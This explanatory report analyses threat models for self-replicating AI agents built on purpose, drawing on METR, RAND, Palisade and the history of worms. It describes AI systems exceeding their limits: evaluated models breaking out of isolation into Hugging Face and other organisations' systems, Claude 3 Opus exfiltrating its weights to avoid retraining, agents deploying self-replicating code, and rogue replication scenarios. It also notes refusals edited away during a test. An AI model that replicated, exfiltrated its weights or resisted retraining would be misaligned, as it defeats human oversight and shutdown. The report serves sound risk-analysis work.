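# Threat models for deliberately designed, capable self-replicating AI systems

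## Self-replicating AI systems and the people who might build them

A self-replicating AI system, or replicator, is an AI agent that sets up working copies of itself on other machines, and those copies can do the same. It resembles a computer worm, which is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to the next without human action. Unlike a worm, which follows a fixed program, a replicator can adapt to a machine that nobody described to it in advance.

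Researchers have mostly studied replicators as one way in which people could lose control of AI. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, Palisade Research, 2026) names the developers OpenAI and Anthropic and the evaluation group METR among those who treat self-replication as a key capability in such scenarios. In the usual scenario, a model escapes from its developer. A skilled group could also build a replicator on purpose, and several of the usual assumptions would then no longer hold. Security specialists record such assumptions in a threat model, an explicit account of who might cause a harm, with what abilities and resources, by what steps and against what defences.

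### Models, weights and scaffolds

An AI model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, by doing arithmetic with a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs the model on enormous amounts of data and adjusts the weights until the output is good. Inference means running the trained model to produce output.

Training an AI model is expensive, but running it, known as inference, is cheap. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the estimated cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Someone who obtains a model's weights avoids the cost of training. According to RAND, they then need only computing power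 for inference and the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into), which the weights themselves may reveal.

Many developers offer hosted models, whose weights stay on the developer's own servers while customers send requests over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.

An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold. The model by itself only produces text. The scaffold, which some researchers call a harness, is the software and text files around the model that give it memory, tools and instructions. It runs the model's output as commands on a computer, feeds the results back as new input, and repeats this until the task ends.

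### Copying a file and setting up a working copy

Weights on a disk do nothing until a machine with enough memory loads them, runs them and connects them to a scaffold. For this reason, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, uses the term self-replication only for deploying a complete, functional replica without human supervision. The replica must include the weights, the application code and the runtime environment (the supporting software the model needs to run). A model can succeed at moving weights much more often than at getting a copy to work. In Palisade's laboratory tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 moved a set of weights to the new machine in 86% of the runs it did not refuse, but had a copy answering requests in only 16%.

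A copy that answers requests may not replicate any further. Air and colleagues apply a stricter standard, chain replication, which requires the new copy to attack another machine and produce a copy there. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines autonomous replication as the ability to both create and maintain copies. It distinguishes this from exfiltration, in which a model transfers its own weights to an outside server, and from adaptation to the environment there.

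Researchers can test these abilities separately or together. A component test measures one skill that replication requires. An end-to-end test covers the whole process, from reaching a new machine to producing a working copy that can continue replicating.

Whether a population of copies grows depends on its doubling time and on the removal rate, which is the share of running copies that defenders find and clean up each day. If the number of copies would double every T days without any removals, a removal rate of 1 − 2^(−1/T) holds it steady. That is about 7% a day for a doubling time of ten days and 50% a day for a doubling time of one day.

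### Fifty kilobytes or a terabyte

A weight-carrying replicator copies its model's weights to the machines it reaches, or downloads them again, and runs the model there. A scaffold-only replicator copies only the small files that define it and calls a model hosted elsewhere.

The text files that define an agent are much smaller than a large model's weights. The online essay *Personality Self-Replicators*, from early 2026, uses the example of OpenClaw, a popular free framework for running agents. The files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another total about 50 kilobytes, and anyone can download the rest of the software. A model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each takes up a terabyte. The larger of the open-weight models that Palisade tested takes up about 119 gigabytes, which is still more than two million times the size of the OpenClaw files. Over a slow home connection of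 10 megabits per second, the text files would arrive in a fraction of a second and the 119 gigabytes of weights in a little over a day.

The small replicator can run on almost any rented server, but it depends on a model provider for all of its reasoning, and the provider can look for suspicious requests and refuse them. The essay points out that such an agent can switch to another model or provider, so one company's refusal would not necessarily stop it. A weight-carrying replicator needs no outside model once the transfer is complete, but it can only run on machines with graphics processors (GPUs) that have enough memory for the model. According to Air and colleagues, only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have such GPUs, though that fraction is growing.

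### Where a replicator might come from

Air and colleagues distinguish two threat models. In one, people deliberately deploy self-replicating agents. In the other, which they call the rogue case, an AI agent replicates on its own initiative.

A rogue agent faces barriers that a human builder can avoid. If it is a hosted frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, it has to get its weights out of the developer's servers or recreate them, and find hardware powerful enough to run them. RAND said in 2024 that frontier models take up terabytes of storage, and that this size helps defenders because it makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. Someone who starts from an open-weight model does not need to steal the weights and can rent the first machines. Air and colleagues do not consider the rogue agent's barriers permanent, because small open-weight models are improving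 quickly and a capable system might find cheaper ways to run.

A rogue agent must also try to replicate. Air and colleagues distinguish this propensity from capability, which is whether the system can succeed if it tries. The evidence on propensity is patchy. They cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus exfiltrated its weights in 35–80% of trials after researchers had trained it on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% without that training. They also cite evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, which saw no spontaneous attempts at replication even as its measure of the capability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. This uncertainty mostly disappears when someone builds a self-replicating system deliberately, because the builder chooses the goal and can discard a model that will not pursue it.

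*Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats an uncontrolled AI agent as a new category of threat actor. It argues that existing frameworks assume attackers have human motives, work on human timescales and face the limits of human organisations. It does not cover AI systems that people direct. A deliberately built self-replicating system would fit neither category well, because it would serve a human motive but act at machine speed.

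Accidents are a third origin, and in 2026 AI agents did enter systems that nobody meant them to reach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models under evaluation got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. No person directed them to do so, and they were largely looking for answers to their test questions. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet connection, but a misconfigured test had left one open. No model copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape in these incidents. Meta also reported a break-in during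 testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

These cases differ in how closely they resemble the rogue one. OpenAI's models got past a barrier, whereas Anthropic's used access that was already open, and Anthropic concedes that the line between an operational failure and an alignment failure is not perfectly sharp. An experiment by Anthropic comes closer to replication. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports that three Claude agents, each told to rewrite the same shared software in a different programming language, used self-replicating code against one another without being asked to. However, an agent writing a worm is different from an agent copying itself.

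Neglect could have a similar result. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classes rogue replication partly as a failure to manage the life cycle of agents. In such a failure, an organisation believes it has shut its agents down, but copies keep running, using resources and taking actions that outsiders can still trace to that organisation.

That leaves the people who release a replicator themselves, and they differ greatly in skill. A careless or unskilled builder releases one by mistake, as a stunt, or without the ability to make it last. *Personality Self-Replicators* mentions an enthusiast who wants to create and release self-replicating agents because the idea is exciting. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, tried to talk the enthusiast out of it and failed. A capable builder is a skilled, funded person or group that designs a replicator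 on purpose, tests it and corrects its faults before release. Air and colleagues see reasons for criminals and state-aligned groups to deploy replicators deliberately, including to collect intelligence and to keep access to systems they have already broken into.

The origins can also overlap. People may choose, for money or out of conviction, to help an agent that began to spread by accident, and a capable builder may lose control of what they built.

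### How capable is "capable"?

Threat planning needs more precise terms than "skilled" and "well funded". RAND's 2024 study provides a scale of five operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints and reuses. Each level describes a single operation by the people, time and money available to it, and includes everything the levels below it can do.

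| Level | Comparable effort | Budget for the operation | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
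| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from varied professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for a handful of operations |

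The budgets understate what actors at the upper levels can do. An OC4 operation also has vast existing infrastructure and the legal cover of a state, and the leading cyber powers can each run more than a hundred such operations a year. RAND notes that these actors reuse the tools they develop, so each additional operation costs far less than starting from nothing.

RAND devised the scale for attackers who steal model weights from AI companies, so it applies only roughly to people who build self-replicating systems. OC3 seems a reasonable minimum for building a capable one, since ten professionals with several months and up to a million dollars can divide the work and test the result. A gifted individual at OC2 might also manage it. The scale counts human labour, and AI agents now do a growing share of that labour, so the table's headcounts probably overstate how many people the work requires.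 Air and colleagues expect that even actors with few resources may soon be able to deploy self-replicating agents. Deploying an agent is easier than designing one that survives a determined clean-up, and the upper levels of the scale matter mainly for the harder task.

### What changes with the builder

A rogue agent must get hold of weights, hardware and money and then keep itself running, all without help, and it fails if any step is beyond its ability. Before release, a capable builder can do whatever the AI does badly, such as choosing the model, writing the scaffold and paying for the first machines. Only the steps that every new copy must repeat have to work without help. A test of whether a model could manage the entire sequence alone therefore requires more of the model than this builder needs. The tested system may also be weaker than the builder's, because Air and colleagues did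 not tune their scaffolds to particular models or train any model for replication, and they think either step could raise success rates.

Testing before release makes a large difference because replication takes several steps, and all of them must succeed. Suppose there are eight steps, the number of milestones Air and colleagues track, and that each succeeds or fails independently. If each step works 80% of the time, the whole chain works about 17% of the time. If repairs raise each step to 95%, the chain works about 66% of the time. A capable builder can test for months, while an escaping model may get one attempt in an unfamiliar environment and a careless builder may not test at all. Testing has limits, though, because no private laboratory reproduces the variety of real networks or the reactions of people trying to shut the system down.

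Safeguards on hosted models matter much more in some threat models than in others. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the scaffold and instructions of its public ChatGPT product. Anthropic likewise judges that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour it found. Such safeguards can prevent accidents and hinder anyone whose scaffold-only replicator calls a hosted model, but they have no effect on an open-weight model running on someone else's machine. That model may have been trained to refuse harmful requests, but its new owner can train it to stop refusing. Anyone who avoids the safeguards must do without the strongest hosted models. OpenAI expects this disadvantage to shrink, because it predicts that many outside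 models, including open ones, will soon match the abilities its own models showed in July.

Finally, a threat model may wrongly count on the builder's mistakes. Amateur software tends to have flaws that defenders can use against it, and *Personality Self-Replicators* lists security holes in agent frameworks among the possible routes to a shutdown. Defenders have an even greater advantage in accidents, because the system has a responsible owner. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in within a day of the alert that started its investigation, and told Hugging Face. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it first saw signs of trouble and contacted the three affected organisations four days later; the two it could reach had noticed nothing. A deliberate builder does not warn the victims. Defenders also cannot learn much about the best builders from the ones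 they catch. RAND observes that most advanced attackers persist for years before discovery, so an estimate based only on detected operations will understate what such attackers can do.

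## What published risk analyses assume about the builder

Several of the best-known analyses of self-replicating AI rest on argument and rough estimates, and they make quite different assumptions about who starts the replicator. METR assumed an AI with no human backing, two researchers at the Australian National University assumed a state weapon, and the essay on personality self-replicators mostly assumed hobbyists. Many of their conclusions about money, hardware and shutdown follow from these assumptions.

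### An AI that has to support itself

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, a METR report, gave the name autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) to a group of four abilities. An AI system has ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following on its own:

- earn an income, whether by freelancing or by committing crimes online;
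- turn what it has earned or acquired into more computing power;
- install its own weights and scaffold on new systems, and improve itself;
- recognise that a strategy has failed and try another.

The list does not include escaping from a developer. METR wanted a threshold that would still limit the risk if somebody leaked or stole the weights. Malicious people could then also fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular purpose). So the report allows for human involvement at the start, but after that the AI has to earn the money to cover its own costs.

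METR was concerned about the scale at which a system capable of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) might operate. Such a system might run for years as thousands or millions of copies, which could use their resources to make more copies or perhaps to train more advanced successors. At that scale, even crude crimes such as blackmail could do serious harm. The report does not estimate how fast the copies would multiply or what they would cost. It claims that once a system is capable of ARA, it becomes much harder to put limits on what it might achieve.

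Kinniment and colleagues also tested four agents, built on GPT-4 and Claude, on 12 tasks that they considered easier than ARA itself. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. The researchers concluded that casual users of those models were highly unlikely to come close to ARA without fine-tuning. They did not extend this conclusion to people who could fine-tune, build better scaffolds or write custom tools, a distinction close to the one between unskilled and capable builders.

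The test procedure also accounted for a capable builder, to a small extent. When an agent refused a step, a person edited the refusal into agreement and let the agent continue. In one test, which asked an agent to trick a volunteer into giving up a password, this happened ten times, or in about 6% of the agent's actions. The researchers did this to measure ability separately from willingness, and partly to get some idea of what malicious people with fine-tuning access might achieve. They also noticed that the released version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not fine-tuned for replication, completed a few more tasks than an earlier version with less fine-tuning. The two versions ran with slightly different scaffolds, so the comparison is only suggestive.

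A capable builder can supply the first two abilities on METR's list, at least for a while. If each copy needs one rented GPU at a dollar an hour, running it for a year costs $8,760. The million dollars that a criminal syndicate has on RAND's scale would then run 114 copies for a year with no income, or 14 if each copy needs eight GPUs. This is enough to get started and to survive some setbacks, but a replicator would still have to earn or steal computing power to reach the far larger populations that worried METR.

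### METR's estimates of income and hardware

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in November 2024, turned the list of abilities into a scenario about an AI agent that no human controls. The agent has to escape, earn money, buy computing power, and avoid shutdown long enough to grow into a large population.

METR made rough estimates for the middle steps. It calculated that agents with 5% of the market in business email fraud, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment, would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It estimated that consumer gaming GPUs, which shops sell to anyone, made up about a tenth of the computing power then used for inference. After consulting specialists on shutdown, it concluded that agents competent at concealment could probably hide most of their computing sites from the authorities. It found no decisive barrier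 to large-scale replication.

These numbers show that enough money and hardware exist, but not that an agent would get them. The 5% market share is an assumption, and the agent would be competing for victims with human fraudsters who already have tools and contacts. The shutdown estimate also depends heavily on the agent being "competent". An escaped model might lack that competence, but a capable builder can supply it, so the estimate applies more readily to deliberately built systems than to the escaped models METR was writing about.

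METR has since concentrated on other questions. Its *Progress Report* (2025) lists its work for that autumn as assessing the near-term risk of losing control of frontier AI, measuring capabilities (including the automation of AI research), and testing how well automated monitors work. In 2026 METR examined whether AI models could start "rogue deployments" inside AI companies. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a commentary on the findings, traces the models' possible motive for doing so to training, which rewards them for very aggressively solving, or appearing to solve, the problems they receive.

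This order of priorities makes sense for an organisation worried about misaligned models. A model inside an AI company is already close to its weights and a great deal of hardware, so it can skip most of the steps in the 2024 scenario. But this reasoning does not apply to deliberate builders. A criminal group with an open-weight model has no use for a company's internal servers, and its motive does not depend on how the model was trained.

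### A weapon designed by a state

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) assumes a builder with plenty of money and staff. It covers fully autonomous agents that plan and carry out cyber operations for a state. Dubber and Lazar argue that a weaker state could gain leverage over a stronger one by using such an agent to threaten its electricity, fuel or water. The agent could also work as a "dead hand", which retaliates automatically if an attack destroys the state's leadership or cuts the country off from the internet. They think this would appeal especially to smaller powers that cannot afford nuclear weapons.

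In mid-2025 they knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed such an agent. They judged that existing AI tools could handle nearly every stage of an attack, but were weakest at making decisions on their own throughout a long operation. Replication would make an agent harder to switch off, because its copies would be spread across many networks instead of running in one data centre. The designers might build replication in, or the agent might work out that extra copies help it finish its task.

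The paper's only forecast is that a resilient version, spread over many machines, would probably arrive a few years after the capabilities of 2025, particularly if a well-resourced state pursued it. It does not estimate a probability, a growth rate or a cost. The authors concede that splitting a model across distant machines makes it slower and dependent on unreliable connections, but they regard this as an engineering problem that money can solve.

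The state they describe has great resources but is careless, so it is not quite a capable builder, who would test a replicator and correct its faults. They expect an arms race to push states into using these agents before testing them fully, and they fear a catastrophic accident, either a deployment that goes wrong or an escape during development. A more patient state would make fewer mistakes and have a reason to keep control, because a threat that nobody can withdraw is of little use in bargaining. (The dead hand is an exception, since it is supposed to work when nobody is left to give orders.) But if a patient state did lose control, its agent would probably be harder to remove than a rushed one.

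Dubber and Lazar also warn governments not to hand such agents to proxy groups, which may lack the discipline to use them safely. This complicates a threat model, because the people who release a replicator may not be the people who designed it. For example, a hacker-for-hire group at the second level of RAND's scale could run a replicator that only an actor at the fourth or fifth level could have made.

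The paper answers three objections, one of which is that autonomous agents are too fragile to work without supervision. It replies that computer networks are easier to interpret than the physical world, and that the WannaCry and NotPetya worms of 2017 did more than $14 billion of damage with a few hundred kilobytes of code that could not adapt. The worms only partly support this reply, because an agent has more ways to fail than simple code does. It depends on a large model that must load, run and keep making sensible decisions on every new machine.

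Another objection is that moving a large model would expose it. The paper lists four known data breaches in which hundreds of gigabytes left an organisation without timely detection, which shows that one large transfer can go unnoticed. A replicator that carries its own weights has to repeat the transfer for every new copy and then keep a GPU busy, so each copy is another chance for somebody to notice. A capable builder can reduce the chance of detection per copy, but the total chance still rises with the number of copies.

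Dubber and Lazar doubt that an international ban would hold, because cyber weapons are cheap and deniable, and a state cannot prove which weapons it has without making them useless. They expect a ban to have the least effect on the states and criminals most willing to take risks.

*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a March 2026 report by the research group Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), covers similar topics but considers a wider set of builders. The institute expects these agents to give advanced offensive capabilities to criminal groups and states with fewer resources. The report also describes two unlikely but very serious risks: autonomous cyber operations could trigger an unintended nuclear escalation, and people could lose control of a rogue deployment for a sustained period. Its seven recommendations cover understanding the threat, defending against it, and developing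 such agents responsibly.

A companion article to the report, published in Just Security, argues that states and other attackers have powerful incentives to move in this direction. It cites a campaign that Anthropic attributed in November 2025 to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly thirty targets and automated 80 to 90% of the operation, although using an American company's hosted model risked exposing it. The campaign did not involve replication, but it weakens the assumption that a well-resourced attacker will always wait for a perfect private tool.

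### Hobbyists and drift

The scenario in *Personality Self-Replicators* needs much less skill, because the agents it describes are scaffold-only replicators. According to the essay, current models can easily copy an agent's files to a server and start a new copy there. Paying for the server is harder. Some servers are free, and an owner may have left the agent a means of payment, but it will probably have to raise money eventually through work, donations or fraud. Many early experiments with self-funding agents have failed, and the essay notes that hype makes the successes hard to assess.

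This scenario doesn't require anyone to want a lasting replicator, since an owner might stop paying attention. According to the essay, evolution makes the result dangerous. Agents can edit the files that define them, so copies come to differ, and those that spread best become more common. Over time, the population gets better at surviving and more inclined to try, within the limits of the models the agents call.

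Selection of this kind can be slow. Suppose a population of replicators doubles every ten days, and a variant that doubles every nine days makes up 1% of it. If nothing else changes, the variant needs about 600 days to reach half of the population. Larger advantages spread much faster, and an agent that reasons about its own failures can improve without waiting for selection. But a capable builder does not need drift, because a team can compare two versions in a laboratory within days and release only the better one. Drift may even be a nuisance to such a builder, since copies that rewrite their own instructions can abandon the builder's purpose.

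The essay predicts real but bearable damage, similar to that of computer viruses, in the form of scams, spam and wasted computing power. It ranks copying weights as the greater danger because models able to do that might be capable enough to threaten a takeover. This ranking makes sense for rogue models but fits a deliberate builder less well, because someone can copy freely downloadable weights to a new machine even if the model is nowhere near capable of a takeover.

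By the essay's estimate, shutting down the agents could be anywhere from simple to very difficult. It would be very difficult if they ran an open-weight model on hosting that no company controls. A capable builder would choose this combination, though a hobbyist might also arrive at it by luck.

### Can a replicator afford to run?

The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, complained that scenarios of runaway replication rarely account for computing limits or economics. He still thinks honest work would keep an agent running, though it probably would not pay for training new models. Online work pays little per task, but software can do it around the clock, and a single reward for reporting a software flaw can reach tens of thousands of dollars, enough for several months of computing. Crime pays far better, and Rohlf puts the average ransomware payment in 2024 at about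 $5 million.

Rohlf's doubts concern what the agent can do and where it can run. Language models need powerful GPUs, which most machines lack. An agent also cannot study a remote system from the inside, which makes that system's weaknesses harder to find and exploit reliably. Well-designed isolation should keep the agent from reaching other systems. He concluded that the likelihood of autonomous replication was "extremely low in the short to medium term", partly because no model at the time had the necessary hacking ability.

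That last premise no longer holds. In 2026, AI agents got into other systems without step-by-step human direction, both in the laboratory replications by Air and colleagues and in the break-in at Hugging Face. The hardware limit has loosened as smaller models have improved, though it still excludes most machines. A capable builder also weakens Rohlf's other two points. The agent doesn't have to break out of an isolated environment if the builder never put it in one, and a team can take its time studying widely used software before release. Rohlf accepted that bad actors could remove a model's safeguards or build it without them.

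He notes that law enforcement cannot deter an AI agent, because the threat of arrest means nothing to it. A human builder gives defenders an advantage, because arrest can deter someone with a name, colleagues and somewhere to live. Arresting the builder would not remove the copies already running, but it would end the repairs and the funding. The threat of arrest is much weaker for a state's own hackers.

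Other critics argue on more strictly economic grounds that replicators will get only the computing power that nobody else wants. Running the largest open-weight models well takes skill and expensive equipment, and large companies get better prices than a replicator can. Owners of valuable hardware also tend to notice when somebody else is using it. Those who disagree answer that a replicator can steal its resources instead of buying them, and that it only has to be good at spreading. A model good enough for that may fit on an ordinary machine with a decent graphics card. Which side is right depends on how well defended ordinary machines will be, and neither side can settle that by reasoning about prices.

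Another argument is that human-assisted replication will arrive before autonomous replication because it requires less of the AI. A company that sells the services of AI agents can let them do some of the work of renting servers and starting new copies, while its staff fix problems and keep the power to switch everything off. Human-assisted replication may also outcompete autonomous replicators. If many firms do it, competition will push the price of AI services down towards the cost of computing, leaving no profit for agents that need it to keep running.

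The squeeze affects replicators that earn their money legally, but it has little effect on one that steals its computing power or has a sponsor. The point about timing matters a great deal for deliberate builders, because they too can help where the AI fails. Suppose each new copy needs ten minutes of a person's attention. Ten people working eight hours a day could then start 480 copies a day. The number of copies would grow steadily rather than double, and growth would stop when the people stopped, so the system would not be a replicator in the strict sense. It might still be all that a criminal group wants, and running it would give the group daily practice at removing the steps that still need a person.

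### A benchmark or a threat model?

Some AI safety researchers hold that ARA began mainly as a benchmark, a concrete measure that roughly tracked other dangers, and that people later mistook it for a danger in its own right. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) shows how easily the benchmark and the danger can be confused. It refers to the "ARA threat model", in which replication is an essential step towards an AI forming a fleet of agents and going out of control, and then describes METR's 12 tasks as a benchmark of the abilities involved. METR's 2023 report supports both readings, since it proposes a threshold for limiting risk and also describes what millions of copies might do.

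Researchers who find the threat model weak argue that rogue replicators would operate on the fringes of society, constantly evading attempts to shut them down. To remain important, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies with a fraction of the computing power. Meanwhile, those companies would be giving sensitive work to millions of possibly misaligned models, which seems more worrying.

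Defenders of the autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) threshold reply that an AI unable to replicate is unlikely to do anything much worse by itself, so ruling out ARA rules out most direct danger. They add that if governments agreed to slow AI development, replicators outside anyone's control might carry on regardless. Critics answer that a world able to agree on a slowdown could also cut off replicators' access to hardware. Some defenders would accept that this limits the replicators' scale but still maintain that roughly human-level agents could be hard to eliminate completely.

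Much of this dispute is about AI takeover, but a deliberate builder usually wants something more modest. A replicator that steals documents for an intelligence agency only has to work for as long as the agency needs it, even if it falls behind the leading companies. A deliberately built replicator could therefore do serious harm even if the critics are right that rogue replication is a poor route to world domination.

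Because METR chose tasks easier than autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), an agent that fails most of them almost certainly lacks ARA, while an agent that passes them all may or may not have it. Neither result applies directly when a capable builder is involved, because the builder can provide the accounts and money that an agent failed to get. But ARA may require only the skills of a decent software engineer, while surviving a coordinated clean-up requires security expertise, so a model could pass every test and still make a replicator that defenders remove within a week.

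### Replication in the companies' safety frameworks

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that state which model capabilities would require stricter protections. The first versions of the three best-known frameworks all covered self-replication. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 made early signs of autonomous replication one of the triggers for its third safety level. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 included replication under "model autonomy", one of the four categories of risk it tracked. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 had a threshold for models that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of themselves on rented hardware.

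Within a year and a half of these documents, all three companies had dropped replication as a formal threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced it with a checkpoint for autonomous abilities, which called for further evaluation but did not automatically trigger stricter safeguards. Its new formal threshold for autonomy concerned AI research and development. Google DeepMind removed its autonomy threshold in February 2025 and kept its thresholds for cyberattacks and machine-learning research. In April 2025 OpenAI moved autonomous replication and adaptation to a list of research categories, which it would study without committing to particular safeguards.

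These changes fit METR's own shift towards the automation of AI research and what models might do inside companies. They also make sense if replication was only ever a proxy for general autonomy, because better measures of autonomy then make a replication threshold redundant. Losing that threshold matters less for deliberate builders than it might seem, because a company's framework governs only that company's models. The company would have used the threshold to decide when to guard its weights more closely or restrict access, which would not have affected somebody running another developer's open-weight model. Thresholds for cyberattack capability are a partial substitute, since getting into new machines is often the hardest step, but they do not measure whether a new copy can keep itself running and produce another.

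### Would clumsy replicators come first?

Several of these discussions argue, more hopefully, that clumsy replicators need less ability than good ones, so they should appear earlier, cause limited harm, and frighten people into preparing. *Personality Self-Replicators* suggests that small agents of this kind might serve as a rehearsal for larger threats. It also urges hosting companies, model providers and financial services to plan now, arguing that defenders may be able to eliminate a population of replicators before it spreads and evolves.

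The first half of the argument is plausible, because there are many more hobbyists than skilled teams, they face no approval process, and a scaffold-only replicator is cheap to start. If Dubber and Lazar are right about the arms race, even a state might release a half-tested system and so give an unintended warning. AI agents have already given some warning by accidentally breaking into real organisations.

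An early, clumsy replicator is a useful warning, though, only if people have time to notice it and act before a good one appears. A capable builder can shorten that time, and only the builder knows how long it is. Unlike amateurs, who fail in public, a skilled team can test privately and has no obligation to release early versions, so the first replicator outsiders see may come after many failed attempts.

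Both sides also learn from public failures. Defenders generally have to explain how they removed an amateur's replicator if other defenders are to benefit, and the next builder then learns which mistakes to avoid. Defenders benefit more than the builder when their response is general, such as fixing software flaws or protecting passwords, because this makes replication harder for everyone who attempts it. A response that fits the first case too closely helps the builder more. For example, if the early replicators all call hosted models, model providers might become very good at spotting and blocking them. People might reasonably feel that they had dealt with the problem, yet the measure would do nothing against a replicator that carries its own weights.

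People may also fail to treat the early cases as a warning. An agent that quietly pays for its server and does no visible harm gives people little reason to act, and a steady run of minor scams may become just another online nuisance, as spam did. A good warning has to be dramatic but do little harm. Amateurs may well provide one, but no one can count on it, and a builder who wants lasting access has good reason to avoid drama.

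The warning argument therefore applies best to builders who are impatient or depend on the same hosted services as the amateurs, and least to a patient group that uses open-weight models and wants to stay unnoticed. Preparing for that group means acting on existing evidence instead of waiting for an incident.

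## What past worms and present attackers show

Most of the evidence about people who might deliberately build self-replicating AI comes from ordinary computer worms. People have released worms since 1988, for money, for sabotage or to show off, and investigators have analysed many of them. A worm's behaviour is fixed at release, so every copy has the same mistakes. An AI agent might notice some of its mistakes and work around them. Even so, the history of worms shows how often skilled people make mistakes, and which of them choose to release something they cannot call back.

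### Errors that stopped worms, and some that did not

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the first worm to spread widely across the internet in November 1988. By the usual estimate, it reached about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time. It had no payload (the part of malicious software that does the intended harm). But Morris made the worm reinfect machines too often, and copies piled up until those machines became unusable. Administrators noticed within hours. A trial on a small private network would probably have revealed the problem.

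Code Red, which attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001, is close to a natural experiment on the value of fixing errors. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, describe two versions. The first, released on 13 July, never infected many machines because a fault in its random number generator made every copy try the same addresses. The second appeared six days later with the fault corrected and the code otherwise nearly unchanged. Moore, Shannon and claffy, in *Code-Red*, counted more than 359,000 computers infected in less than 14 hours, and cite an estimate of over $2.6 billion for the cost of the worm and its later strains. A builder who tested the worm would have fixed the fault before releasing it.

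Other errors do not affect how well a worm spreads. The Slammer worm of 2003 infected at least 75,000 computers, most of them in about 15 minutes. Moore, Paxson and colleagues found two notable bugs in its random number generator. These bugs made the worm harder to measure but did not slow it down. Sloppy code is therefore poor evidence that a worm will fail, unless the errors affect something the worm needs in order to spread.

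WannaCry, released in May 2017, is the best-known case of a serious error by a worm's creators, and they were not amateurs. The United States has indicted three North Korean military hackers for it. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reports that WannaCry infected about 230,000 computers in roughly seven hours, encrypting their files and demanding a ransom. Each copy first checked whether a certain web address existed and stopped if it did. A security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered the address for a small fee, which prevented most further damage. The security company Kryptos Logic later estimated that this prevented 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections, at least sixty times the number of computers already infected.

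The ransom system failed too. The attackers had no way to match a payment to a particular computer, few victims paid, and the accounts took in only about $250,000. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the worm caused $1–4 billion in damage. Hutchins suspects that it got out before its developers had finished it.

Halstead and Righetti place North Korea at the fourth of five levels on RAND's scale of attackers. The North Korean group behind WannaCry had the resources to test its worm, but either skipped the tests or lost control of the worm before completing them. A threat model that assumes well-funded, well-staffed attackers are careful would have been wrong about WannaCry.

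### Signs of planning

The Witty worm of March 2004 long served as the standard example of a carefully prepared release. It attacked one company's security products and reached most of the vulnerable computers in about 45 minutes. Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, estimated that it infected at most 12,000 computers. Shannon and Moore watched the outbreak through a "network telescope", a large block of internet addresses with almost no real computers behind them, where any incoming traffic is suspicious. They saw 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds. They calculated that the odds of a single copy infecting that many by chance were worse than one in 10^607, and concluded that the worm's author had chosen or compromised the first victims in advance.

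The security blog Errata Security (2014) offers a more ordinary explanation. Some of the vulnerable products ran on devices that monitored traffic to very large blocks of addresses, and Witty could infect such a device by sending a packet to any address in its block. The US Army had many of these devices. They would have been infected within seconds, while ordinary computers, with one address each, took much longer. Shannon and Moore's odds therefore don't apply, because their calculation assumed that every victim had only one address.

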